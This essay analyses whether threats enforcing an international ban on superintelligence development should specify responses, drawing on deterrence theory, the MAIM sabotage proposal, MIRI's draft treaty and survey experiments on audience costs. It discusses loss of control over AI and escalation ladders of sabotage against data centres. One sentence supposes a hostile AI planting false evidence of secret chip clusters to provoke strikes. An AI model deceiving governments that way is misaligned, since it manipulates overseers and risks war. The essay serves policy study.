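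Governments have no such box, but a crisis or a small war can work like one. Schelling believed that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky. He pictured the brink of war as a curved slope on which anyone might slip, rather than a cliff edge where one decides whether to jump.

States enforcing a compute ban could create a risk of war by stopping ships that carry chips to a violator. Nobody would intend a naval battle, but warships at close quarters sometimes collide or open fire by mistake. Threatening a moderate risk of war would also suit cases where the violator is a company that its government only partly controls. If the coalition had threatened certain war and the government couldn't stop the company in time, the coalition would have to start the war or lose its credibility.

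Deterrence works only if backing down is safe, and in an AI race it may not be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, contrasts the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable as people at most mental work) with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear power that waits will survive, provided it could still retaliate after an attack. In the paper's model of the AI race, a state that waits either comes under the winner's domination or, if the winner loses control of its AI, suffers the same ruin as the winner. A ban could make waiting safe again, but only if each state could check that the others had stopped.

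### Why vague wording is something else

Schelling's argument is a poor defense of vague threats, because the threat in his roulette box example is specific. The Russians know the demand, the odds and the disaster. Neither they nor the box's owner knows when the wheel will stop. By contrast, a government that warns of "grave consequences" leaves the threat unclear and keeps the whole decision for itself. Schelling saw some sense in keeping an enemy guessing about events that neither side controls, but little in keeping him guessing about one's own motives.

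The distinction is less sharp in practice, as he also recognized. What a government does in a crisis may depend on who takes part in the decision and which studies are finished, so even its own leaders can't be sure what it will do. A coalition is even less predictable. Under MIRI's draft any party may act alone, so the United States couldn't guarantee a violator that China would hold back. This is probably the best argument for open wording, since the uncertainty would be real. But a coalition doesn't need vague wording to benefit from chance. If it published the exact list of ships it meant to stop, the danger of an accidental battle would remain.

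Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, ran survey experiments relevant to both vagueness and loss of control. They asked 800 British adults to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. The first version was vague, with Putin adding only that Russia could detect such an attack. Everyone then read a second version, in which he threatened to respond immediately by launching at least one nuclear weapon. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning rose from 35% to 56%, and the share who supported ignoring it fell from 54% to 45%. The explicit threat also made people see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending.

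These results count against vague threats, but less than they seem to. Respondents who saw the explicit version also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order to the Russian military. Some may have reacted to that evidence of intent rather than to the plainer wording.

The half of respondents who read that a computer would launch the weapon automatically put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would make the final decision. The evidence for an advantage from automation was somewhat inconsistent across this study and two later ones, one of them with 117 members of Parliament. Where the advantage appeared, it fits Schelling's view that a threat is more believable when its maker can't call it off. But the imaginary machine would fire whenever it detected an attack, leaving nothing to chance, so it resembles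 the Norwegian mobilization directive more than the rocking boat.

### A formal model of ambiguity

Economists have shown mathematically that ambiguity can make everyone safer, but they have usually studied ambiguity about weapons. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, study a big power facing a small one that may have weapons of mass destruction. One of their motivating cases is Saddam Hussein, who told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons but refused to remove the doubt abroad because he thought this would embolden his enemies.

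In the model, the small power starts unarmed and can pay for a weapons programme that may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, and the big power decides whether to attack. The big power may be a dove that doesn't want to attack, a hawk that attacks either way, or an opportunist that attacks only if the small power seems weak enough. The small power doesn't know which type it faces, and the big power can't tell whether the small power is "normal" or "crazy", meaning more likely to do something like share its weapons with terrorists.

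Some invented numbers show how secrecy can discourage arming. Suppose the big power has a 50% chance of being a dove, 40% of being an opportunist and 10% of being a hawk. An attack does 10 units of damage to the small power, or 5 if it has weapons to fight back with. A weapons programme costs 1 unit and works half the time. If inspectors reveal everything, a successful programme cuts the chance of attack from 50% to 10%, and the expected loss from 5 to 0.5. A 50% chance of saving 4.5 is worth 2.25, which is more than the programme costs, so the small power arms. If nobody can see whether the small power has weapons, having them doesn't change the chance of attack, and they are useful only for fighting back. When that chance is 40%, the programme is worth 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 1, the same as its cost, so the small power does equally well whether or not it arms. It has to arm some of the time, because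 otherwise opportunists would have little to fear.

Baliga and Sjöström assume that weapons are cheap enough to tempt a small power whose arsenal everyone can see, and prove that with full disclosure it always tries to arm. With full ambiguity, a normal small power sometimes refrains if weapons are not too cheap. If weapons are expensive enough, every type of big power prefers ambiguity. Under ambiguity, some opportunists still attack a state they would have left alone had they known it was armed. When weapons cost less, some opportunists would rather have inspections, but a tough message demanding them makes the small power more likely to arm.

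None of this shows that a compute coalition should keep quiet about its response. In the model, the small power is ambiguous about what it has, whereas the coalition would be ambiguous about what it would do. The small power is always unsure whether it faces a hawk, but Baliga and Sjöström don't compare a big power that commits to a response with one that stays silent. The big power can send only a tough or a conciliatory message, and neither is binding.

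Doubt would also have the opposite effect under a ban. In the model, doubt about whether the small power is armed protects it, because finished weapons would make an attack dangerous. A half-built ASI can't defend anyone, so suspicion of an ASI project would make an attack more likely. The coalition would see any state building ASI much as the model's big power sees a crazy small power, which it is more willing to attack if it is armed. Even with weapons other than ASI, doubt can fail to protect a state. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because it believed that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction, which he had declined to disprove.

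The model's point about assurance does apply to a compute ban. In the model, inspections lead to arming because a big power that finds its neighbour defenceless can't promise not to take advantage. A state that opened its data centres to inspectors would likewise reveal how far behind it was, and it would want some guarantee that stronger states wouldn't exploit this.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

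The best-known proposal for deterrence in AI, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), has no compute limit and no treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025).

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no great power can safely watch a rival race for superintelligence, because the rival could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They therefore expect states to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and to hesitate to start one because all states know this. They argue that the great powers are already in this position. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium as unworkable, since they expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force.

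Hendrycks and colleagues' example of an escalation ladder begins with espionage and rises to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. Above that are open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, and then physical attacks on the same targets. The top rung includes large attacks on many data centres and threats to assets unrelated to AI. They want governments to make the ladder clear to one another and their readiness to use it "common knowledge", so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. MAIM is therefore fairly explicit about the measures but much vaguer about what would trigger them, a "destabilizing" AI project, and critics doubt that rivals could observe one in time.

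Covert sabotage does not fit this scheme well. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it hides the saboteur. But a developer who blames a failed run on faulty chips has not received a warning. The sabotage delays the project, as denial is meant to, without showing anyone where the limit is.

The range of options could also shrink. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer deterrence of this kind to a race, but they worry that AI projects could become very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage. Deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which they call "dangerously unstable". Ambiguity would also stop being useful, because a target that could see that only one option still worked would know what the response had to be.

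### Do red lines have to be exact?

Several critics complained that MAIM lacked clear red lines. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that the original paper had discussed one, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. More importantly, they argued that deterrence doesn't need exact lines announced in advance. It works by shaping a rival's sense of risk, and they regard precise red lines, ambiguity and continuing communication as three ways to do this.

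They offer the American power grid as an example of useful ambiguity. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has said exactly how destructive an attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the grid.

But it's hard to know whether the threat is what has protected it. A country at peace with the United States would gain little from causing a blackout and would probably lose access to networks it might want to attack in a war. Rivals have also moved some way towards the line. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. Besides, a national blackout is plainly hostile, whereas a large training run looks like ordinary business until someone sets a limit on its size.

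Hendrycks and Khoja's other example is the word "reasonable", which appears throughout the law and constrains people even though no statute defines it exactly. They contrast it with tax law, which they say is unusually fragile because it avoids such terms. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from taxes, which he admires for being predictable. American tax law lets businesses deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses, so it is less of an exception than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. But they are right that exact rules invite evasion. A developer facing a cap of 10^25 operations could stop just below it, or split one training run into two. A broadly worded clause against deliberate evasion could accompany the cap and cover such tricks.

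The word "reasonable" works in law because courts have spent centuries deciding what it covers, and a driver who misjudges it usually pays damages. Under a compute ban, no court would have defined the word beforehand, and a state that misjudged it could lose its data centres.

Both examples concern a vague line, and neither shows that the response should be vague. In the grid example, the generals named the most drastic response there is. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to clarify the escalation ladder and to signal when they would move to more severe sabotage. They also accept that a line can be too vague, and say that a rival would learn almost nothing from a threat of sabotage at the arrival of "AGI". They propose that governments keep talking, so that each learns how the others would react to particular developments. If talking fails, states can use the first mild acts of sabotage to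 signal that a rival has gone too far.

This takes time, and both sides must interpret events in roughly the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, one of the drafters of MIRI's agreement, has argued that it could take days or weeks, which would leave little time for diplomacy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about the balance of power. A government that believed it was behind might see mild sabotage as an attempt to keep it there, and speed up its AI development.

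### A detailed plan with a vaguer public statement

A government can also be exact in private and vague in public. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) recommends a national AI deterrence strategy of this kind for the United States, with a detailed and largely classified policy to guide government departments and a short public statement that is "deliberately less specific". Researchers from the security company Irregular, RAND and elsewhere published the agenda in July. It draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked a national AI deterrence strategy as the most important priority.

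The strategy is meant to protect American AI systems from theft and sabotage by foreign states, not to enforce a ban. In one respect it works against MAIM, which depends on each side's projects remaining vulnerable. If the United States convinced China that sabotaging an American data centre would bring heavy retaliation, it would weaken the threat of sabotage that is supposed to restrain American developers.

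The same arrangement might still suit the enforcers of a ban. Gekker and colleagues want officials to work out in advance how responses should vary with the offence and establish what the law allows. Officials could then respond quickly and in proportion, instead of improvising as the US government did after the invasion of Kuwait. They would state the red lines clearly in public but not specify the response to each act, so they would not have promised a measure that turned out to be wrong for the case.

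But a secret plan can't make the target think a response is more likely. Gekker and colleagues warn that a government without a declared posture may suffer the harm of escalation without having first gained any deterrence. A government with an excellent secret plan could end up in the same position unless it showed some sign of the plan, such as a military exercise or a new law.

A coalition would find it even harder to keep its plans secret. The United States can hide its plans from China, but under MIRI's draft the two would lead the enforcement of the ban together. They are the countries best able to build a superintelligence, and both would have to help write the plan for stopping one, so both would know what it said.

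## The case against relying on threats, however worded

Some scholars doubt that the wording of a threat matters much. They think a government judges a threat by whether the state making it is strong enough to carry it out and has enough at stake to want to. Other critics hold that threatening force over AI is dangerous or wrong, however the threat is worded. These objections are independent, since someone could believe that plain threats of force work very well and still oppose them.

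### Power and interests

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press made the fullest case that wording matters little. He studied what leaders said in private when deciding whether to believe an enemy. If reputation mattered, they should have talked about whether the enemy had kept its word before, but Press found that they talked mostly about the military balance and what the enemy had at stake.

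On Press's reading, calculations about British military strength mattered more to Hitler than Munich did, although Hitler's remark about the "little worms" he had met there seems to contradict this. In the same speech, he told his generals that British rearmament had hardly begun and that Britain could send at most three divisions to the Continent.

Press's best case is Berlin. In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to take their troops out of West Berlin and said he would otherwise hand control of the access routes to East Germany. The ultimatum had a clear demand, a deadline and a named consequence. The West stayed, and Khrushchev did nothing when the deadline passed. He set another deadline in 1961 and dropped that one too. Press found that American and British officials still took him more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew, even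 though his credibility should have collapsed. In October 1962 Kennedy's advisers still feared that he would move against Berlin if they attacked the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Jonathan Mercer had reached a similar conclusion in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia. He started from a psychological finding that people tend to explain unwelcome behaviour by character and welcome behaviour by circumstances. So observers see a rival that stands firm as stubborn, but if it backs down, they attribute that to the situation and don't expect it to happen again. A state can therefore earn a reputation for firmness among its enemies but can hardly lose it by backing down.

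If Mercer is right, one of the main arguments for naming the response fails, because a coalition that broke a published promise would lose no credibility with foreign governments. Its own voters might still punish it.

Later research found that records do matter. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo argued in 2015 that crises are the wrong place to look for the effects of reputation, because a government that takes a rival's record seriously may never start one. If it does, it has already taken that record into account, and its leaders discuss whatever is new. They studied which states faced challenges at all, and found that states that had backed down in earlier disputes were challenged more often. Some of those states may have been weak in ways the statistics missed, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with Mercer's claim.

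Danielle Lupton, in *Reputation for Resolve* (2020), used survey experiments and archives on how the Soviets saw Eisenhower and Kennedy to show that leaders acquire personal reputations from what they say as well as what they do. Firm statements create expectations, and a leader who then fails to act badly damages that reputation. So wording matters on her account, but a specific threat can damage a leader's credibility as well as build it.

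Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's setting is probably closer to a compute ban than Press's, because the ban is meant to stop a government from starting a project at all. The leaders in Press's cases had also spent years studying what their rivals cared about. Nobody knows how much the American or Chinese government fears superintelligence. The target of a threat therefore has to guess how likely the coalition's leaders think a catastrophe is, and their decision to strike depends heavily on that estimate. Suppose a strike on a data centre would do the coalition 100 units of harm and a catastrophe would do it 10,000. If its leaders put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, leaving the project alone has an expected harm of 500, so they strike. If they put it at 0.5%, the expected harm is 50, so they don't.

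A clear statement would help the target guess what the coalition would do, but any government can issue one. The coalition's own behaviour would be better evidence. A government that had shut down its largest training runs, at great expense, would have shown that it took the danger seriously. A government that continued them would struggle to persuade North Korea, however it worded its threats.

### Would the enforcers enforce?

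Some of Yudkowsky's critics replied to his 2026 essay that the states he wants to enforce a ban have a record of not enforcing agreements. Under the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads on its territory in return for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, and no one sent troops to stop it. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb anyway. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff while it was a party to the convention banning such weapons. The critics think governments of all kinds tend to promise the maximum and then call a partial retreat a success.

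Other readers answered that the record is better than this. North Korea, whose government was very determined, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and did not test a bomb until 2006, 21 years later. Sanctions on Iran have lasted for decades. Western countries gave Ukraine a great deal of military aid, even though nobody thought the war might end humanity. Every country also leaves some of its own laws unenforced, and nobody concludes from this that laws have no force.

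Ukraine is a poor test of named responses because the Budapest Memorandum named hardly any. The United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders, to consult, and to go to the UN Security Council if someone attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Russia broke its promise to respect the borders, but the United States and Britain had never promised to fight if that happened.

The critics' argument is also in tension with Press's. The critics assume that reputation matters when they say that nobody will believe the enforcers because of Ukraine. Press would reply that the enforcers' conduct over Ukraine reveals little about what they would do if they thought their own survival was at stake. If he is wrong and their record does matter, then it also matters whether they make promises that others can check, which is the case for naming the response.

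Limited power to coerce is a more serious problem, at least when the target has nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with a huge lead in AI could not easily coerce a nuclear-armed one. The target can answer any threat to something it values enough by raising the risk of nuclear war. Fearon is writing about what AI would let its owner do, but his argument applies equally to a coalition that wants North Korea to close a data centre.

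Wording may matter more against weaker states. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, grants that a threat can be more credible when it states both what would trigger retaliation and what form it would take, though he shares the usual worries about evasion and lost flexibility.

### The danger in the threat itself

Most of the argument about whether threats over AI are too dangerous has concerned MAIM, the proposal for deterrence by mutual sabotage. Mueller, Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr criticized it in a RAND commentary in March 2025, and Mazarr has since restated their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, or would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. They therefore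 expected each country to watch the other with growing suspicion, and predicted "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also pointed out that a state that halts its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. In the earlier formula, a response that stops the project deters when dq, the target's estimate of the chance of a response, exceeds G/(G + L). If the target would lose nothing beyond the project, L is zero and the threshold is 1, so any chance of avoiding a response makes the attempt worthwhile. In practice the target would also lose expensive hardware, but if it hoped to gain $1 trillion and risked losing a $50 billion data centre, it would still go ahead unless it thought a response was more than 95% likely.

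Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't deter. A state determined to race would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a fair defence of sabotage as denial, but it also implies that the coalition should expect to carry out its threats and so can't dismiss the danger of escalation as hypothetical.

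In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence stable. Each side could recognize a nuclear attack, see it coming and know who had launched it. Each could also expect its own weapons to survive, to get through and not to launch on their own, and both sides understood all this. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM clearly lacks four of these: an unmistakable line, visibility, attribution and a shared understanding. They are unsure about the other three.

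Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some of these don't apply, because a state would sabotage a project before it succeeded, not in retaliation for an attack, so it wouldn't matter much whether the target knew who had done it. That deals with attribution and the survival of retaliatory weapons, but not with visibility or whether the sabotage would work. Commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM conceded that both problems make it less stable than nuclear deterrence. A compute ban would do better on two points, because its text would define a line and inspectors would provide some visibility.

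A ban would still face Wildeford and Delaney's other main objection, that the target can deter the enforcers. They suggest that China's leaders might rather risk American domination than the nuclear response that the United States has threatened for severe cyberattacks. They also observe that people regard training an AI as ordinary business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Until that changes, a government that struck first would look like the aggressor to most of the world.

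Yudkowsky's 2023 article drew a related objection. If Xi Jinping threatened to bomb Silicon Valley's data centres unless the United States dismantled OpenAI and banned AI research within six months, hardly anyone would expect Washington to comply. It would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite further demands. It would probably speed up its AI research and move the data centres somewhere safer. China would then have to back down or start a war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller. A treaty with many signatories would carry more weight than one country's ultimatum, but a nuclear power that refused to sign would see it as much the same kind of threat.

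A mistaken belief that a rival has broken the limits could be as dangerous as a real violation. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a state that wrongly believes its rival is training an advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has begun hiding its work. The state considers firing missiles at the site to uphold deterrence. Critics of Yudkowsky's 2023 article said that a hostile AI could exploit such a policy by spreading false evidence of secret chip clusters.

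Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that governments that deter one another would train their AI systems to defeat an enemy, which could make the systems more likely to seek power. They don't reject deterrence, though. A race would bring similar dangers, and they say they can't tell whether deterrence or a race is more likely to end in nuclear war.

### Whether the threat is legitimate

The United Nations Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence, and the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that where using force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, argues on moral grounds that sincerely threatening to do something wrong is itself wrong, though less so than doing it. It also argues that a state with just cause to use force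 normally has just cause to threaten it, and may even have a duty to threaten force before using it.

The legal basis for MIRI's draft is uncertain. Article 51 of the Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues that pre-empting an attack may be legal, but striking merely to prevent a future danger usually isn't. The Security Council could authorize a strike, but any of its five permanent members could veto it, and two of them, the United States and China, are the countries most likely to build a superintelligence.

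The moral case against these threats depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose Uganda, which had never signed the agreement, built a large computing cluster to look for a cure for a disease that was killing its people. Some critics think it would be plainly wrong for outsiders to order Uganda to stop and bomb the cluster if it refused. Someone who thought the cluster had a 50% chance of killing everyone would call the bombing self-defence, while someone who put the chance at one in a million would call it murder. Rewording the threat would not resolve their disagreement.

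The wording of a threat still makes some difference to its legitimacy. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* holds that the target must be able to understand a threat, and that whoever makes it must not add new demands once the target complies. It also calls deliberate ambiguity about force morally worrying, because a state must prepare its forces to make the threat believable and might then misjudge the situation and use them. By these standards, Article XII's published list of measures is better than a warning of grave consequences, but the Article's loose rule about evidence is hard to defend.

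### The reply that the race is the danger

Hendrycks and Khoja think many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about the race to superintelligence. With or without a policy of deterrence, states would have poor information about one another's projects, and sudden breakthroughs would frighten them. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models. The RAND commentary called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja say this description better fits an attempt to dominate everyone else.

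Mazarr rejects their premise. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would offer one country complete control. Without such a moment, nobody would have much reason to start a war. But Mazarr acknowledges that leaders act on what they believe, and Trump, who has said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, does not seem to expect gradual progress.

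Hendrycks and Khoja have a good argument against dropping the threats while the race continues, because the temptation to strike would remain. Their case against replacing the race with an agreement is weaker. *Against racing to AGI* argues that limited forms of inspection and enforcement, agreed beforehand, are unlikely to increase the risk of military escalation. If the temptation to strike exists with or without threats, governments may already know about it, in which case announcing it would add little to deterrence.

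### Rewards, export controls and verification

Making restraint more attractive to a state can work as well as making action more frightening. Mueller calls this approach "reassure and reward". He is discussing how to dissuade states from attacking AI projects, but the reasoning also applies to a ban. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders found their existing situation intolerable. A coalition could offer states that accept inspections a share of the benefits of safer AI, or technical cooperation with its companies.

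The earlier formula shows how a reward compares with a threat. Suppose a complying state receives a benefit worth R, and loses it if the coalition catches it cheating and responds. The reward then works exactly like an addition to the penalty, and cheating is a bad bet when:

dq > G/(G + L + R)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, a state offered no reward is deterred only when dq exceeds 0.5. Adding a reward of the same size lowers the threshold to one third. With that reward but no penalty, the threshold is again 0.5.

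A conditional reward contains a threat to take the reward away, so it still requires someone to detect cheating and be willing to act. Stopping a payment is much cheaper and safer than bombing a building, so the target is more likely to expect it, which raises q. But the coalition must pay whenever the reward succeeds, while a successful threat of force may cost little beyond the preparations. Some states might also start suspicious projects to be paid to stop.

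North Korea's case shows that rewards can delay a weapons programme, but also that it is hard to separate their effect from that of threats. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme for 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years, which accounts for a good part of the 21-year delay. But just before the deal, the United States had been preparing sanctions and had considered bombing the plutonium site. The agreement collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly pursuing a second route to the bomb, through enriched uranium. A state rewarded for keeping its large data centres closed could likewise look for a way to train AI without them.

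Rewards have to be credible too. Ukraine's experience gives other states reason to distrust promises made in return for giving something up. Mueller advises making benefits continuous and conditional on good behaviour, so that neither side gains much by breaking the bargain. A steady supply of chips for permitted uses would fit this advice better than a single large payment.

Export controls can work without any threat. A country that can't buy advanced chips will find it harder to build a superintelligence, whether or not it believes the coalition would act on a threat. But if a country is denied chips however it behaves, it has no reason to accept inspections and a strong reason to make its own chips. Offering chips as a reward for accepting inspections would give countries a reason to comply.

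Some proposals for avoiding threats would not enforce a ban. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to protect those projects by dispersing and hardening them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making AI projects more resilient. These measures might well prevent a war, but they would also protect the work that a ban is supposed to stop. Mazarr's plan also still involves threats, since he wants each side to keep the ability to retaliate if attacked.

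Verification would raise d, the chance of catching a violation, but someone must still act on what the inspectors find. Even Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favor cooperation much more than MAIM's defenders do, think enforcement would have to be very strong. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point and admit that concrete proposals are scarce. Sanctions are also threats, so their disagreement with Yudkowsky is mainly over the use of force.

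How much enforcement the two leading powers need depends on what their leaders believe about the race. In the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to the race's supporters, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, so inspections alone can't stop the race. Only a penalty for racing or a reward for restraint could, and it would have to be worth more than 2 to work even when a country expects the other to race.

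Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own version accounts for the dangers of a race and the benefits of cooperation. Each side gets 5 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a country that races alone gets only 3. Holding back is now the better choice for a country that thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will do the same. They mean the numbers to show only the order of the outcomes, so the one-in-three threshold is not an estimate. But leaders who ranked the outcomes this way would need inspectors to reassure them about each other far more than they would need a threat of airstrikes.

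## Do specific public threats bind the leaders who make them?

A leader who has publicly promised to bomb an illegal data centre might find it embarrassing not to. The claim that a threat is more believable when it names a response depends largely on that embarrassment. Political scientists call it an audience cost, meaning the political harm a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then not carrying it out. They have argued for thirty years about how large it is.

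### Tying hands and sinking costs

The theory comes from James Fearon, the political scientist who doubts that AI could help a state coerce a nuclear power. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a war of attrition in which either side's leader can, at any point, go to war, give in or let the crisis escalate further. Giving in brings an audience cost, which grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

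An example with invented numbers illustrates how a public threat might change a leader's decision. Suppose that any leader would lose 20 units by enforcing a compute ban. By letting a violation pass, a frightened leader would lose 30, a worried leader 15 and an indifferent leader 2. Without a threat, only the frightened leader acts. Now suppose each of them has made a public threat and would lose another 10 by backing down. The worried leader would then lose 25 by letting the violation pass, so she acts too.

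The indifferent leader still wouldn't act, since she would lose only 12 by backing down. But the audience cost makes her reluctant to threaten. She loses 2 if she stays silent and 12 if the target calls her bluff, so bluffing makes sense only if she thinks it has more than a five-in-six chance of working. A target that hears a public threat can therefore infer that the leader probably means it. Wording matters if it changes the size of the audience cost. If a vague warning added only 3 to the loss from backing down, the worried leader would lose 18 by backing down and 20 by acting, so she would back down.

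Fearon later distinguished tying hands, which is what the audience cost does here, from sinking costs in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). His example of a sunk cost is mobilizing troops, which a government must pay for at once. Money already spent gives a leader no reason to fight, because it is gone either way. Spending it is informative only because a leader who didn't care would have kept the money. A government that stopped its own largest training runs would be sinking costs, while one that published a list of penalties would be trying to tie its hands.

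Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilization both costs money and makes fighting more attractive, because it improves the odds of winning. Keeping bombers within range of a suspect data centre would do the same. Even so, leaders in Slantchev's model sometimes bluff.

A leader can commit herself most firmly to a threat by giving the decision to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz found that British respondents thought a Russian nuclear threat more credible when a computer would carry it out. In the published version of that research, *Delegating Destruction* (2026), 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% when Putin would make the final decision.

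### What the survey experiments found

Audience costs are hard to measure in real crises, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty will avoid making empty threats. For *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz instead ran survey experiments in which Americans read about a foreign invasion. In some versions the president stayed out, and in others he threatened to use force and then backed down. Respondents thought less of the president who backed down, under a wide range of conditions. Many complained that he had been inconsistent, had damaged the country's credibility or was incompetent.

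Researchers later repeated the comparison with about 14,000 people in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. Backing down reduced support for the leader in all seven countries, with the smallest drop in India. But the average effect was about half as large as in Tomz's original American sample.

Those experiments compare making a threat with making none. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, came closer to testing the effect of a threat's wording. In late 2006 they had Americans read that a foreign government had massed troops on a smaller neighbour's border and then invaded, while the United States did nothing. Roughly 800 people read each of three versions. The president's approval was 40% if he had said from the start that the United States would stay out, 25% if he had said it "will not tolerate" the invasion, and 16%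 if he had said the American military would protect the smaller country.

Naming the military therefore increased the penalty for backing down, but most of the penalty came from having made any threat at all. This fits Scott Sagan's worry that even ambiguous nuclear threats can catch a president in a "commitment trap". However, a promise of military protection is both stronger and more specific than a refusal to tolerate something, so respondents may have punished the broken promise more because of its strength rather than its specificity.

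Trager and Vavreck's second experiment, with 2,500 people during the 2008 election campaign, compared backing down with fighting. A president who promised military protection and then did nothing had 24% approval. One who kept the promise but lost the war and more than 4,000 American troops had 40%. If voters behave like this, a president who has specifically threatened military force has a strong reason to use it. Advocates of specific threats want this, but the president would still have that reason after a strike on a data centre had stopped being useful.

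Outside observers also tend to find precise threats more credible, as Schwartz and Horowitz's respondents did when Putin named nuclear weapons. But none of these experiments tests a published list of several measures like the one in Article XII of MIRI's draft, or deals with enforcing limits on AI.

Leaders can also reduce the penalty with a good excuse, and voters seem to accept new information more readily than a change of mind. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz gave Americans similar scenarios in which the president could point to new information that made backing down prudent. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, 2011) reports that, in their 2009 draft, they found that audience costs then "shrink dramatically". In Trager and Vavreck's experiment, the president explained instead that force was not in American interests at the time and that he would use diplomacy,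 and this didn't help him at all.

Under a compute ban, a leader who wanted to back down from a threat could often cite new facts. A government that judged a cluster to be an ASI project in March might decide in April that it was running a climate model. An exact rule about evidence would make this excuse harder to use. If the treaty said that a refused inspection was enough to trigger a response, a leader could hardly claim that new facts about the cluster had made a response unnecessary.

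Leaders can also avoid carrying out a threat by substituting a milder measure. Good Authority, a political science website, mentions research on leaders who reduce audience costs by imposing economic sanctions instead of backing down entirely. Article XII would make this easy. A government that had talked about airstrikes could intercept a shipment of chips and say, correctly, that this was on the list. The list might therefore commit the government to some action, but not to a severe one.

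Audience costs may not work for economic threats. In the survey experiment reported in *Trade Rage*, Americans disapproved of a president who threatened to raise tariffs, but they generally supported backing down. Voters might see export controls on chips differently, as a matter of security, but a government that threatens only economic measures still can't assume that voters will hold it to them. It may not need them to, since threats of measures that cost it little are easier to believe even without pressure from voters.

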